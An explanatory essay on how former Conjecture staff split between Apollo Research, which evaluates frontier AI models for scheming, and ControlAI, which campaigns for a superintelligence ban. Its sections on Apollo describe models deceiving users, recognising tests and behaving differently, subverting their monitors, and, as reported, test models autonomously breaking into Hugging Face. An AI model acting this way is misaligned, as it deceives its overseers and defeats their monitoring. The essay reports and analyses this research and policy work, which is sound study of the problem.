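# Working with frontier AI companies or campaigning against them: the split among people from Conjecture

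## Conjecture and where its people went

Conjecture was a London company that worked on making advanced artificial intelligence safe. It announced itself in April 2022, and in March 2026 its chief executive, Connor Leahy, wrote that the project was drawing to a close. In the years between, people from Conjecture helped to build two organisations, Apollo Research and ControlAI. Both fear much the same thing, an AI system that humans can no longer control, but they take opposite approaches to the companies most likely to build one. Apollo tests new models in partnership with the companies that make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and depends on those companies for access to unreleased models. ControlAI campaigns for a law that would forbid anyone to build superintelligence, which is the goal those companies have set themselves.

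Both sides use the same terms. A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Scheming, the failure Apollo most wants to catch, means that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply, so observers can learn very little from its good behaviour. Superintelligence, or ASI, is roughly AI far more capable than humans, though each bill or campaign defines the threshold differently. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an earlier milestone, usually a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A ban is a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence, while a pause is a temporary stop to training frontier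 models.

### From EleutherAI to a company

Conjecture grew out of a volunteer group that wanted to make powerful language models more widely available. Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started the group, EleutherAI, on the chat platform Discord in July 2020. OpenAI had just built GPT-3, then the leading language model, and was keeping the model itself private. The volunteers wanted an open equivalent. They released the Pile, a huge collection of training text, in December 2020, followed by GPT-Neo in March 2021, GPT-J that June and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. GPT-J was the largest open model of its kind when it came out. Safety was part of the reasoning, because some alignment research requires experiments on a large trained model, and few people outside the big companies had one.

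Leahy and Black founded Conjecture with Gabriel Alfour, who had run a firm that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. Accounts of the founding date differ slightly because a team of four was already at work in late 2021, before the company was publicly announced on 8 April 2022 (Conjecture 2022). The early staff were mostly EleutherAI alumni, along with formerly independent researchers such as Adam Shimi.

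Conjecture's money came from venture capital, roughly $10 million of it in 2022. The backers included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe; Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later that year. This was an odd source of funds for a group worried about the commercial race in AI, and Leahy (2022) defended the choice in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*. He argued that a for-profit company with products could raise money fast, and that the more investors it appealed to, the more easily it could pick ones who supported its mission. The founders kept control through a supermajority of the voting shares and the only board seat, and they told investors that they never meant to give up either.

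The new company was much more secretive than EleutherAI had been. By default it would publish nothing, including models, and it would first review each piece of work as a possible "infohazard", meaning information that does harm by spreading. Leahy explained that an open Discord community had struggled to contain infohazards, and that anyone doing serious alignment work was almost certain to come across ideas that would make models more capable. Under a formal policy introduced in July 2022, projects were walled off from one another and only Leahy could see all of them.

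In 2022, Conjecture's tone toward the frontier labs was milder than it later became. Leahy expected AGI soon, from machine-learning methods already in use. He wanted Conjecture to train and study advanced models without pushing their capabilities forward, and he described its agenda as overlapping in several ways with Anthropic's. At that stage, Conjecture planned to solve alignment in time rather than to stop anyone from building AGI.

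### What Conjecture worked on

*Conjecture (org)* (2022), an entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much alignment research first appears, lists three initial research directions for Conjecture: new ways of thinking about large language models, mechanistic interpretability, and the history and philosophy of alignment.

Conjecture's most lasting results came from mechanistic interpretability, which examines the numbers inside a neural network to try to work out how it arrives at its outputs. One obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Conjecture's researchers tried two ways around this problem.

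- The "polytope lens" starts from the fact that many networks divide the space of their possible inputs into a vast number of flat-sided regions, or polytopes, and perform one simple linear calculation inside each. The researchers proposed taking those regions, in place of neurons, as the units to study.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a long list. The hope is that each item on the list will stand for one concept. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report on the method in December 2022.

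Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere later took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a large scale. Millidge, writing as beren (2026) in *Intellectual Progress in 2025*, counts helping to "start the SAE boom" among his achievements at Conjecture. He is judging his own work, but his claim has some outside support. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote that the sparse-coding results had led independent researchers he knew to change direction.

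The best-known idea from the more conceptual side was simulator theory, which two people published under the shared pseudonym janus. According to this theory, a large language model simulates whatever kind of writer or speaker would plausibly have produced the text so far. The "person" a user meets is one of these simulated characters, and the model itself has no fixed character. Shimi ran Refine, an incubator meant to produce new alignment researchers with their own agendas. It seems to have missed that goal, and it ended after 2022.

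In November 2022 Conjecture changed course towards what it called cognitive emulation. It aimed to build deliberately limited AI systems that would reach their answers by steps resembling human reasoning. A person could then follow the steps and know roughly where the system's abilities stopped, which isn't possible with a large model that gives good answers for reasons nobody understands. The programme was ambitious, and outsiders found it very hard to judge because Conjecture withheld much of the detail under its infohazard policy. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the switch. Conjecture was also short of money for its planned expansion. It tried to raise another round from investors close to effective altruism (EA), the philanthropic movement that funded much early AI safety work, but largely failed. By early 2023 perhaps a third of the staff were building products such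 as Verbalize, a transcription tool.

Policy became Conjecture's third line of work and gradually displaced the others, at least in public. Leahy was already talking to British policymakers and giving frequent interviews. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked all labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That November he attended the first international AI Safety Summit, in Britain, and he worked with ControlAI to press governments to halt AGI development. Conjecture continued to make technical plans for a while and published a roadmap for 2025 and beyond. But *The Compendium*, which appeared in 2024 and argues at length that AI threatens human extinction, best shows the position the leadership had reached. Its five authors were Leahy, Alfour, Chris Scammell, Shimi and Andrea Miotti, who was by then running ControlAI.

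### Where they went

The departing interpretability researchers made up a good part of Apollo's first team. *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, 2023) named eight starting members on 30 May 2023, and at least three had come from Conjecture. Sharkey became research and strategy lead, and Braun became lead engineer. The third was Millidge, but a later edit to the announcement struck out his name and added that he had left on good terms for another opportunity.

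Apollo began with two arms, one for interpretability and one for behavioural evaluations, which test a model by watching what it does. According to *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability*, a 2023 recruitment post, Braun and Lucius Bushnaq led the interpretability work with advice from Sharkey. Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer, who had reached Apollo by other routes, led the evaluations with advice from Hobbhahn. Frontier developers came to use the evaluations before releasing their models. The people from Conjecture therefore helped found Apollo but, judging by the early division of labour, had little to do with the part now associated with working with the labs. By 2025 Sharkey had moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company that has since worked inside OpenAI, and Braun and Bushnaq were publishing with him there.

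Millidge, a co-founder of Apollo, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and co-founded Zyphra, which trains AI models and had grown to about 50 people by the end of 2025. He describes it with some pride as a small AI lab beginning to compete with the big ones. He thinks present-day language models pose little threat and can be aligned fairly easily, a view he dates back to 2022 and 2023. He worries more about agents that keep learning after their release, because nobody can test them in advance as thoroughly as a finished model.

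Black also went into evaluation work, but for a government. At the UK's AI Security Institute, he worked on tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves onto new machines without human help. The two people behind janus had left Conjecture in late 2022, before the interpretability researchers. Gao, the third founder of EleutherAI, who was not one of Conjecture's founders, took a job at OpenAI. Of EleutherAI's three founders, one ended up campaigning against the labs, one working for a government testing body and one working at a lab.

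Miotti worked on policy and governance at Conjecture before founding ControlAI in 2023. ControlAI's *About Us* lists him as founder and chief executive and Shimi as a policy researcher. Leahy advised the organisation for years, and in March 2026 he announced both the end of Conjecture and his move to ControlAI as its US director. Unlike Conjecture, which was backed by venture capital, ControlAI is a non-profit in both Britain and the United States. Its central demand, in the words of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, is "prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI", which Conjecture's leaders were already asking for in 2023.

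### How much of a lineage this is

ControlAI can fairly be described as one side of a split among Conjecture's staff. That description is about half true of Apollo, partly because the person in charge there did not come from Conjecture.

Hobbhahn never worked at Conjecture. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists his earlier career as a research fellowship at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, and a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning at Tübingen in Germany. On the *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists* page of the funding platform Manifund, one of Apollo's early donors says they mentored Hobbhahn and that Apollo's agenda is close to the one they would have designed for a new organisation. This suggests that Apollo's intellectual roots extend well beyond Conjecture into the wider alignment field.

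Apollo was also funded differently from Conjecture. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder in the EA world, which had mostly declined to pay for Conjecture's expansion. Hobbhahn left open whether Apollo might one day become a limited kind of for-profit company, but said he would prefer to rely wholly on philanthropic or public money because selling audits could conflict with safety. Leahy had considered a similar choice a year earlier and turned to investors.

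### The 2023 critique

In June 2023, about two weeks after Apollo's launch, two anonymous authors posted a long critique of Conjecture on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The two circles were then in the early stages of separating. The critics judged most of Conjecture's published research poor and thought all of it combined would fall short of a single workshop paper. They said the company had grown from nothing to at least 22 people before it had results to justify the growth, and had no clear plan for when profit and safety came into conflict.

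Their harshest passages were about Leahy. They argued that EleutherAI, under his leadership, had done little for alignment and had sped up the race, partly because the founder of Stability AI, a company known for its image generator, had recruited much of his first team from it. They also accused Leahy of telling funders and officials whatever each audience most wanted to hear. They gave no details and said that their sources had asked for confidentiality, so readers can check very little of this accusation. The complaints about research are better supported, since Conjecture's leaders agreed in their reply that the output had been weak and said they had already written as much in public.

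The authors concluded that people should generally prefer to work at most other AI safety organisations. They named the alignment teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the better options. They were critical of the labs in general (they thought OpenAI "extremely harmful for the world"), but they judged a lab's safety team separately from the rest of the lab, a distinction Conjecture's leaders did not accept.

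Hobbhahn took Conjecture's side on several points. He objected mainly to the critics' confidence. He argued that Conjecture was making risky bets in search of one large success, and that the fair way to judge such a group early on is by how it responds to failure. He thought it had reacted sensibly when its first big project disappointed, by switching to two-week research sprints. He rated the simulator and sparse-coding work more highly than the critics did. Current and former staff had told him that Leahy was direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of human extinction. He also wrote of Leahy, "I could totally imagine working with him productively."

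Hobbhahn had reservations about the leadership style and about cognitive emulation, which he doubted was the best use of the company's time. After an exchange with another commenter, he agreed that a public warning against an employer needs no more proof than a public endorsement does, and that this warning was more justified than he had first thought. He was not neutral, since he had just started Apollo with several former Conjecture researchers, and the critics had disparaged their work as well. Still, his comments are hard to reconcile with the idea that Apollo began as a revolt against Conjecture's leaders. In mid-2023, as head of Apollo, he was defending them, with caveats, against critics who thought Conjecture should get no further funding until it had dealt with their main concerns.

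The sharper disagreement was in the reply from Conjecture's leaders, who called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. They said a dispute over strategy lay beneath the accusations about character. They thought OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, and would have done so without market pressure, so anyone who cared about slowing the race should push for a ban and "strongly oppose the organizations trying to build it". They particularly objected to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluations team had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. Conjecture's leaders thought GPT-4 should not have been released at all, and that ARC's testing had helped to "safety-wash" it, making a dangerous product look responsibly handled. The critics answered that this view of ARC was reasonable, even if they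 might not share it.

The complaint applied just as well to Apollo. Hobbhahn had described his new organisation as a future outside auditor of the same companies. Apollo and ARC's evaluation team agreed on working with the labs, but he wrote that they would differ in methods and scope, with Apollo focusing more narrowly on deception and giving more attention to what goes on inside the model.

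## The case for working with developers

Apollo's case for working with the developers begins with AI deception, by which Hobbhahn meant roughly what Apollo now calls scheming. In the founding announcement of May 2023, he described deception as a crucial part of many catastrophic scenarios. He called detecting it in real models "the most important and tractable step" towards dealing with the problem.

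Detection came first because much other work depends on it. Researchers need to know whether a new alignment method has worked, and a model that only pretends to be aligned can give the same encouraging results as one that is. A good detector would also let developers catch such a model before release and give lawmakers concrete evidence to examine.

The problem looked tractable because researchers could test separately for the things deception requires, such as having goals, working out how to reach them, and having situational awareness, or a model's grasp of what it is and what is happening to it. Hobbhahn compared this to finding that someone has enough uranium for an atomic bomb but cannot build one. Testing for each part separately also made the research safer. Some people worried that an evaluator might create a dangerous deceptive model by accident, or publish a blueprint for one.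 Hobbhahn thought the worry plausible and said that Apollo would keep reviewing the trade-off as models improved.

Apollo could do some of this from outside, and Hobbhahn expected its published research to help even if no developer ever let it audit a model. But he also expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural test. Evaluators would then need "white-box" access, which means examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers. For most leading models, only the developer can grant this access, because it keeps the trained network on its own computers and guards it as a trade secret. An evaluator who refuses on principle to deal with developers therefore cannot examine the internal workings of those models. Apollo planned to work out with developers and regulators how outsiders could do this without putting the developers' intellectual property at undue risk.

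Hobbhahn didn't think auditing alone could produce safe AGI, and said that somebody would still have to solve alignment. But good audits might turn a "one-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one. If testers can catch a misaligned model before it does harm, researchers don't have to get the first dangerous model right and can try again, as engineers do with most other technologies.

He also pledged that if Apollo built the best tools it could, used them on potentially dangerous models and found the tools inadequate, it would make that widely known and argue for preventing the development and deployment of such models.

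### From a test to a rule

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) explains how this work should reduce risk. Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers from Conjecture, led the project. The paper covers audits of models, training plans, security and institutions, but its main argument is about how access can lead, through a series of steps, to law.

An outside auditor with access has some advantages over a developer's own testers. Even at a well-meaning company, internal testers may go easy on a model because they don't want to hold up their colleagues. They also see only their own company's models, whereas an outsider who works with several developers can compare them and tell management, or a regulator, when a developer is being careless.

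The auditor then tests the model for dangerous abilities and for any tendency to use them. These tests can reveal a danger but can't rule one out, at least while most of them measure only behaviour. Apollo thought they were still worth running, since catching some dangerous models is better than catching none.

The next argument concerns published findings. Hobbhahn complained in 2023 that safety researchers carried the burden of proving models dangerous, and wanted developers to have to show that their models were safe, as drug companies and aircraft makers do. Vivid demonstrations might help shift that burden. Apollo Research (2024) describes an early one, prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit, in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived the user it was working for. Publication does not guarantee change, though. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior*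 that audits produce information which other people must then understand and use.

Developers are best placed to act at once on evidence that a model is deceptive, because they can retrain it, restrict it or withhold it. Apollo Research recommended an audit before any change to a model's "affordances", meaning what the model can reach and do in its surroundings, such as whether it has access to the internet. A company that expects an audit may also take more care beforehand, and any resulting delay gives alignment researchers more time. But in 2023 auditors could only make recommendations, which developers were free to ignore.

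Apollo Research wanted the law to require outside audits and to specify what must happen after a worrying result. If recommendations led to nothing, Apollo wrote, "there is not much point in doing audits". Its governance staff advised officials directly. Apollo's *Our Current Policy Positions* mentions meetings with people at the EU AI Office, the UK AI Safety Institute, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

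Apollo openly described how its strategy could fail. The strategy assumes that researchers can learn to align advanced AI by studying the kind of models they already have, and that no sudden jump in ability will produce a model that can fool every test. It also depends on the number of leading developers staying small, on developers not training their models to pass the audits, and on models being unable to escape during training before they are audited.

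Apollo listed "safety-washing", the charge that Conjecture's leaders had brought against ARC, among the ways auditing could do net harm. It believed that careful communication and better methods would keep this risk small. Effective audits also make AI a safer investment and so could attract more money to it. Apollo counted this as a benefit, but a campaigner might find it more troubling than safety-washing.

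### How the strategy changed

For its first few years Apollo mostly tested models that were finished or nearly so. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, it tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, before the model's public release, and ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. Findings of this kind can appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model to describe its abilities and risks. The work became routine, and around the end of 2025 Apollo advertised for an engineer to run evaluation campaigns "every couple of weeks" on the major labs' models.

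Apollo also began doing joint research with OpenAI. In 2025 the two studied how well a form of training could prevent scheming, and later work looked at how models behave when they reason about being watched. This relationship is closer than an outside tester's, because Apollo was helping to find out whether the training worked, with access to models and training methods that it could not have reproduced on its own.

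Meanwhile, the older tests were losing some of their value. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, warned that models increasingly recognised tests and adjusted their behaviour accordingly. A later section covers this problem in detail.

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a move from scheming evaluations to a "science of scheming", the study of whether and how scheming will arise in future systems. Evaluations of current models became the second priority because "they cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". The new agenda covers whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail.

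Apollo expects future models to be much harder to align than current ones, and it suspects that long-horizon reinforcement learning is one cause. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, which on long tasks with many steps may include subtle deception or rule-breaking. Apollo still runs evaluation campaigns, partly to learn which patterns recur across different companies' models, so it needs the developers' cooperation at least as much for the new agenda as it did for the old one. The update describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but no longer includes the interpretability team that people from Conjecture had led.

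Apollo had changed its legal form a few months earlier. It had operated under a non-profit sponsor, Rethink Priorities, and money was tight at the start. In 2023 Hobbhahn estimated that its first-year budget was $1.4 million short and thought Apollo could make good use of another $7–10 million. He had earlier preferred philanthropic money, but in January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, that a non-profit would struggle to meet it, and that AI safety was going to be a large market.

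The venture firm 50Y led a seed round to build products, and the other backers included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. The company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, and philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and research. So Apollo ended up fairly close to the position Leahy had defended in 2022, but with a different safeguard. Conjecture's founders had kept voting control, while Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January 2026, so the only mission director was Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He could object to a decision, but the other two directors could outvote him.

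Apollo Research's main product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. One version monitors an agent live and can block an action or redirect the agent. Another lets a company search past activity for failures. Apollo says that by December 2026 Watcher was monitoring trillions of tokens (fragments of text a few letters long) a month. It argues that this work serves its mission because it learns from real deployments how agents fail, and it intends to publish the lessons so that frontier developers can improve their own monitoring. That seems reasonable, though selling Watcher also means that Apollo now earns money when companies use more AI agents.

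### Why testing the finished model comes too late

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing safety tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that the models acted autonomously. OpenAI had not released them to the public, so a check just before release would have come after the break-in. Hobbhahn wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

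Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published that September, makes the same point about outside testing in general. Companies use their models internally, often long before release, and a misaligned model could do serious harm there, for example by copying itself outside the company's control or corrupting the training of its successor. The risk also depends on things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs and what staff do when an alarm goes off. And a model that can tell it's being tested may behave well until the test is over.

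Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) had given the most detailed version of the argument. It argued that a finished model can hide its scheming only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations. A model partway through training may not yet be so skilled, so it might reveal a bad tendency that later training might hide without removing. Apollo said it was "very uncertain" about this but thought it likely, and argued that even a plausible chance would justify looking. It proposed three levels of access.

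- In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator tests saved copies of the model from different points in training, without seeing the training data. The developer could run the tests itself and send back the results, but an evaluator with direct access can follow up anything odd.
- In a data inspection, the evaluator studies the examples, practice tasks and scores that shaped the model. This can show whether training actually rewarded scheming, and whether one faulty dataset was to blame or a general pressure across hundreds of tasks.
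- In a process review, the developer shares a record of what it noticed during training and how it responded. A team that answers every piece of alarming reasoning by training on nicer-looking reasoning may, after enough rounds, have taught the model to conceal it.

Developers have an obvious reason to refuse evaluators access to their training runs, since their training methods are extremely valuable secrets. Apollo thinks bulk data is fairly easy to protect, because evaluators can work on the developer's own machines with tight limits on what leaves them. An idea that fits in a sentence is harder to protect because an evaluator can't unlearn it, and the usual safeguard is a confidentiality agreement. Apollo notes that financial auditors and chip factories routinely handle competing clients' secrets. It suggests starting with old training runs, or a short stretch of one run, because developers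 won't give access to inexperienced evaluators, who can't gain experience without it.

Developers could do all of this themselves, and to some extent they already do. Apollo replies that the developers' teams are rushed and look mainly for faults that would spoil the product. Even a thorough internal check would convince few outsiders, because the evidence is secret. An independent evaluator can examine the evidence and publish only the conclusion.

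Apollo doubts that offering useful debugging will win developers over, because outsiders are most needed for the problems that developers have the least commercial reason to look for. In a footnote, it adds that regulation could make these assessments compulsory, but "we don't expect this will happen in time". In 2023 Apollo had treated binding rules as a condition for auditing to work. Here it was planning to do without them, which makes its approach depend heavily on the companies' goodwill.

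### Working inside the companies

Developers seemed to show that goodwill in September 2026. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an essay of 12 September in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies to verify a slowdown. These evaluators would be able to see training, testing and internal use as well as the finished model. Leaders of other frontier companies backed the idea.

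Apollo Research responded with a series of posts on how to do embedded evaluations. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the commitments but warns that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. In Apollo's design, the developer makes a specific claim about safety, the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it, and the public gets a report. This has an advantage over asking an auditor whether a model is safe in general, because the company commits in advance to a claim that could turn out to be false.

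For scheming, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on subversion, meaning any attempt by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. A developer must be able to make four claims with confidence if it is to continue safely:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
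3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model's reasoning were subversive, someone would detect it.

The claims depend on one another. A clean test result means little if the model recognised the test, so the evaluator also looks at what training rewarded and how the model behaved in ordinary work. But a clean record there is only informative if somebody would have noticed an attempt to misbehave. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) breaks that last problem into six claims about the systems that watch a company's internal agents. One is that the monitors cover every internal use. Another is that the monitors can be trusted, which is open to question because developers often build them from their own models. Apollo's first chance to try the approach is a four-month pilot at OpenAI, announced in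 November 2026.

### How far this amounts to slowing down

Hobbhahn also took the argument to the U.S. Senate, testifying on 30 September before a subcommittee of its homeland security committee (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*). He presented scheming as a new kind of insider threat. He argued that capabilities were outpacing alignment and that the tools for detecting misaligned models were getting worse, and urged action before models learn to hide their deception.

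Apollo's position on slowing down is conditional. Taken literally, the four claims imply that a developer could not safely continue unless it could support them. A developer that met this condition could build something more powerful without contradicting the argument, whereas a ban on superintelligence would apply whether or not the condition was met.

Apollo has never treated delay as bad in itself. In 2023 it counted extra time for research among the benefits of auditing, and hoped that striking demonstrations might persuade governments to slow AI progress generally. Yet when it proposed assessing training runs in July 2026, it reassured developers that the work could proceed alongside training and so should not delay releases. This reassurance is sensible if the aim is to get developers to agree to the assessments. But it also means that an assessment will not slow development unless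 it finds a problem and the company or a government acts on it.

The July post also raises an awkward question about whether Hobbhahn has kept his 2023 pledge to speak out about inadequate tools and to argue against developing and deploying potentially dangerous models. Apollo has done the first by saying publicly that tests of finished models will not be enough to assess scheming. But in July it asked for deeper access instead of doing the second. Apollo can fairly reply that nobody has properly tried the deeper methods yet, so the condition in the pledge has not been met. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may feel that there will always be a better test to try first.

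### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that needs a company's permission, and often its money, has reasons to be lenient. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." Chan attributed several practical complaints to this dependence, including that testing periods had shrunk from weeks to days.

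Apollo Research itself warned in 2023 that an auditor with only a handful of frontier developers to serve might become sycophantic for fear of losing a large part of its revenue, much as financial auditors did before the 2008 crash. It added that if developers could also pick their auditors, competition would lower both the price and the quality of audits. Apollo proposed that regulators choose the auditors. That is a good solution, but three years later testing before release still depended on voluntary arrangements.

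In the meantime, Apollo relies on its own rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation. These rules make it hard for a developer to buy a favourable report or a share of Apollo, but a developer that dislikes a report can still stop working with Apollo.

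Money from investors and from Watcher could make Apollo less dependent on evaluation fees, provided Watcher's customers are mostly companies other than the developers Apollo evaluates. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Apollo describes Watcher's users as "agent-building scale-ups and multinational enterprises", but in January it had said it would prioritize companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. A large contract with a frontier developer would be hard to reconcile with the letter, which at least one member of Apollo's board, Kokotajlo, signed.

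Dependence can also be social. Maurice Chiodo of the University of Cambridge told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This is a difficulty for Apollo, which argued in 2023 that outsiders were less likely than staff to go easy on a colleague's model. Embedding gives evaluators much better evidence but makes them less independent of the developer.

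Apollo's main safeguard is publicity. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo has already shown some willingness to complain. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that less than three weeks after the pilot's announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly accused OpenAI of narrowing the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

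## The case for campaigning to stop development

Leahy, Alfour and Miotti think nobody should build superintelligence, and that people who privately agree have made a stop harder to win by publicly asking for something milder. They reject the assumption behind Apollo's complaint about OpenAI, that an evaluator with enough access could make frontier development safer.

### Asking for less than you want

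In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) describe an argument they kept hearing from people worried about AI. These people say that stopping progress towards AGI would be great but is infeasible, and that anyone who asks for it will sound extreme and lose influence over the measures that might actually pass. They conclude that it is prudent to argue for those measures, avoid outright lies and keep quiet about the rest of their views.

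They answered that this reasoning assumes a stop is infeasible and helps to make it so. Officials and journalists judge what experts believe by what experts endorse. Suppose 90 out of 100 worried researchers want a stop, but only 10 say so while the other 80 praise a milder policy. A politician who meets all of them will conclude that a stop is a fringe demand. Speaking out then becomes riskier for the 10, which gives the 80 another reason to keep quiet. Leahy and Alfour said people had often told them that they were a minority voice in AI safety. They told anyone who felt trapped by the Overton window, the range of positions that the public treats as respectable, that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

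Their main example was the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company's written commitment to add safeguards or hold back as its models reach set levels of ability. ARC described its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour thought many people who endorsed RSPs privately believed that all AGI progress should stop, and they said the companies used those endorsements against them in meetings. They singled out Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, for his silence on the point.

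As a remedy, they proposed a series of public statements. ARC and Open Philanthropy would announce that in a sane world AGI progress would stop, and that if it continued, there was a more than 10% chance that everyone would die. Safety staff at the labs would repeat this, followed by any company leaders who agreed. Once people could see how many others shared their view, they could organise openly against whoever was still racing to build AGI. The proposers acknowledged that the first to speak would suffer for it.

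This is a persuasive account of how a majority can make itself look like a minority. But it applies only if the majority exists, and the evidence for that is a set of private conversations with people the post mostly doesn't name.

Several readers objected to the word "lying". One EA Forum commenter pointed out that a person can want a $20 minimum wage and campaign for $15 because it might pass, and that this is dishonest only if they hide their preference for $20. Alfour's follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, defines a lie broadly, as communication that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. By that definition the wage campaigner isn't lying as long as the preference is public, so the two sides were closer than their tone suggested. The remaining question was whether praising an RSP while saying nothing about a stop misleads anyone. OliviaJ, in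 *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, agreed that when people don't state their beliefs, they make it harder for everyone else to be honest, but found the talk of lies and cowardice off. OliviaJ once held much the same view as Conjecture, but became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington.

Another commenter thought Leahy and Alfour had the effect backwards, because leaders of the top AI companies had done an enormous amount for the risk's credibility by acknowledging it in public, and Leahy regularly cited them. If Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia had led the field instead, their bosses might have dismissed the whole subject as science fiction. Someone else replied that this was the wrong comparison. Leahy was complaining that the existing leaders sent mixed signals, and his job would be easier if they plainly stated their worry and its consequence.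 The commenter objected that Leahy had also publicly wished these companies did not exist, in which case less worried people would probably be in charge.

ControlAI's later practice partly supports both positions. Alfour shows politicians the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, which the heads of the leading companies signed, more often than any other document. But he complains that the statement is getting old and that those involved have been less explicit since.

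Some people outside the Conjecture circle hold a similar view. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that the book's reception shows people are ready for blunt talk. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies, to be much more explicit about extinction. It is unclear whether a blunter bill would have done better.

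### The race as The Compendium describes it

*The Compendium* (2024) turned the complaint about candour into a full account of the danger for readers with no technical background. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, Leahy said the existing arguments were full of jargon and scattered across blog posts and interviews. He also wanted to "drive a wedge" between people who wanted to stop AGI and people who thought it would be fine if the right company built it. The two groups were allied, he said, and many of their members hadn't noticed that they disagreed. As a result, officials in Washington would hear from people in the AI safety movement that AI might kill everybody, ask whether they should ban it, and be told that they should not.

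*The Compendium* sorts those trying to build AGI into five overlapping groups:

- Utopists believe that they can use AGI to bring about a wonderful future, provided they get there first. Leahy puts Anthropic and many people at OpenAI here.
- Big technology companies want the power that AI brings and now supply most of the money.
- Accelerationists regard new technology as good almost by definition.
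- Zealots, a small group, would welcome the replacement of humanity by AI.
- Opportunists follow the money, and not long ago were following it into blockchain.

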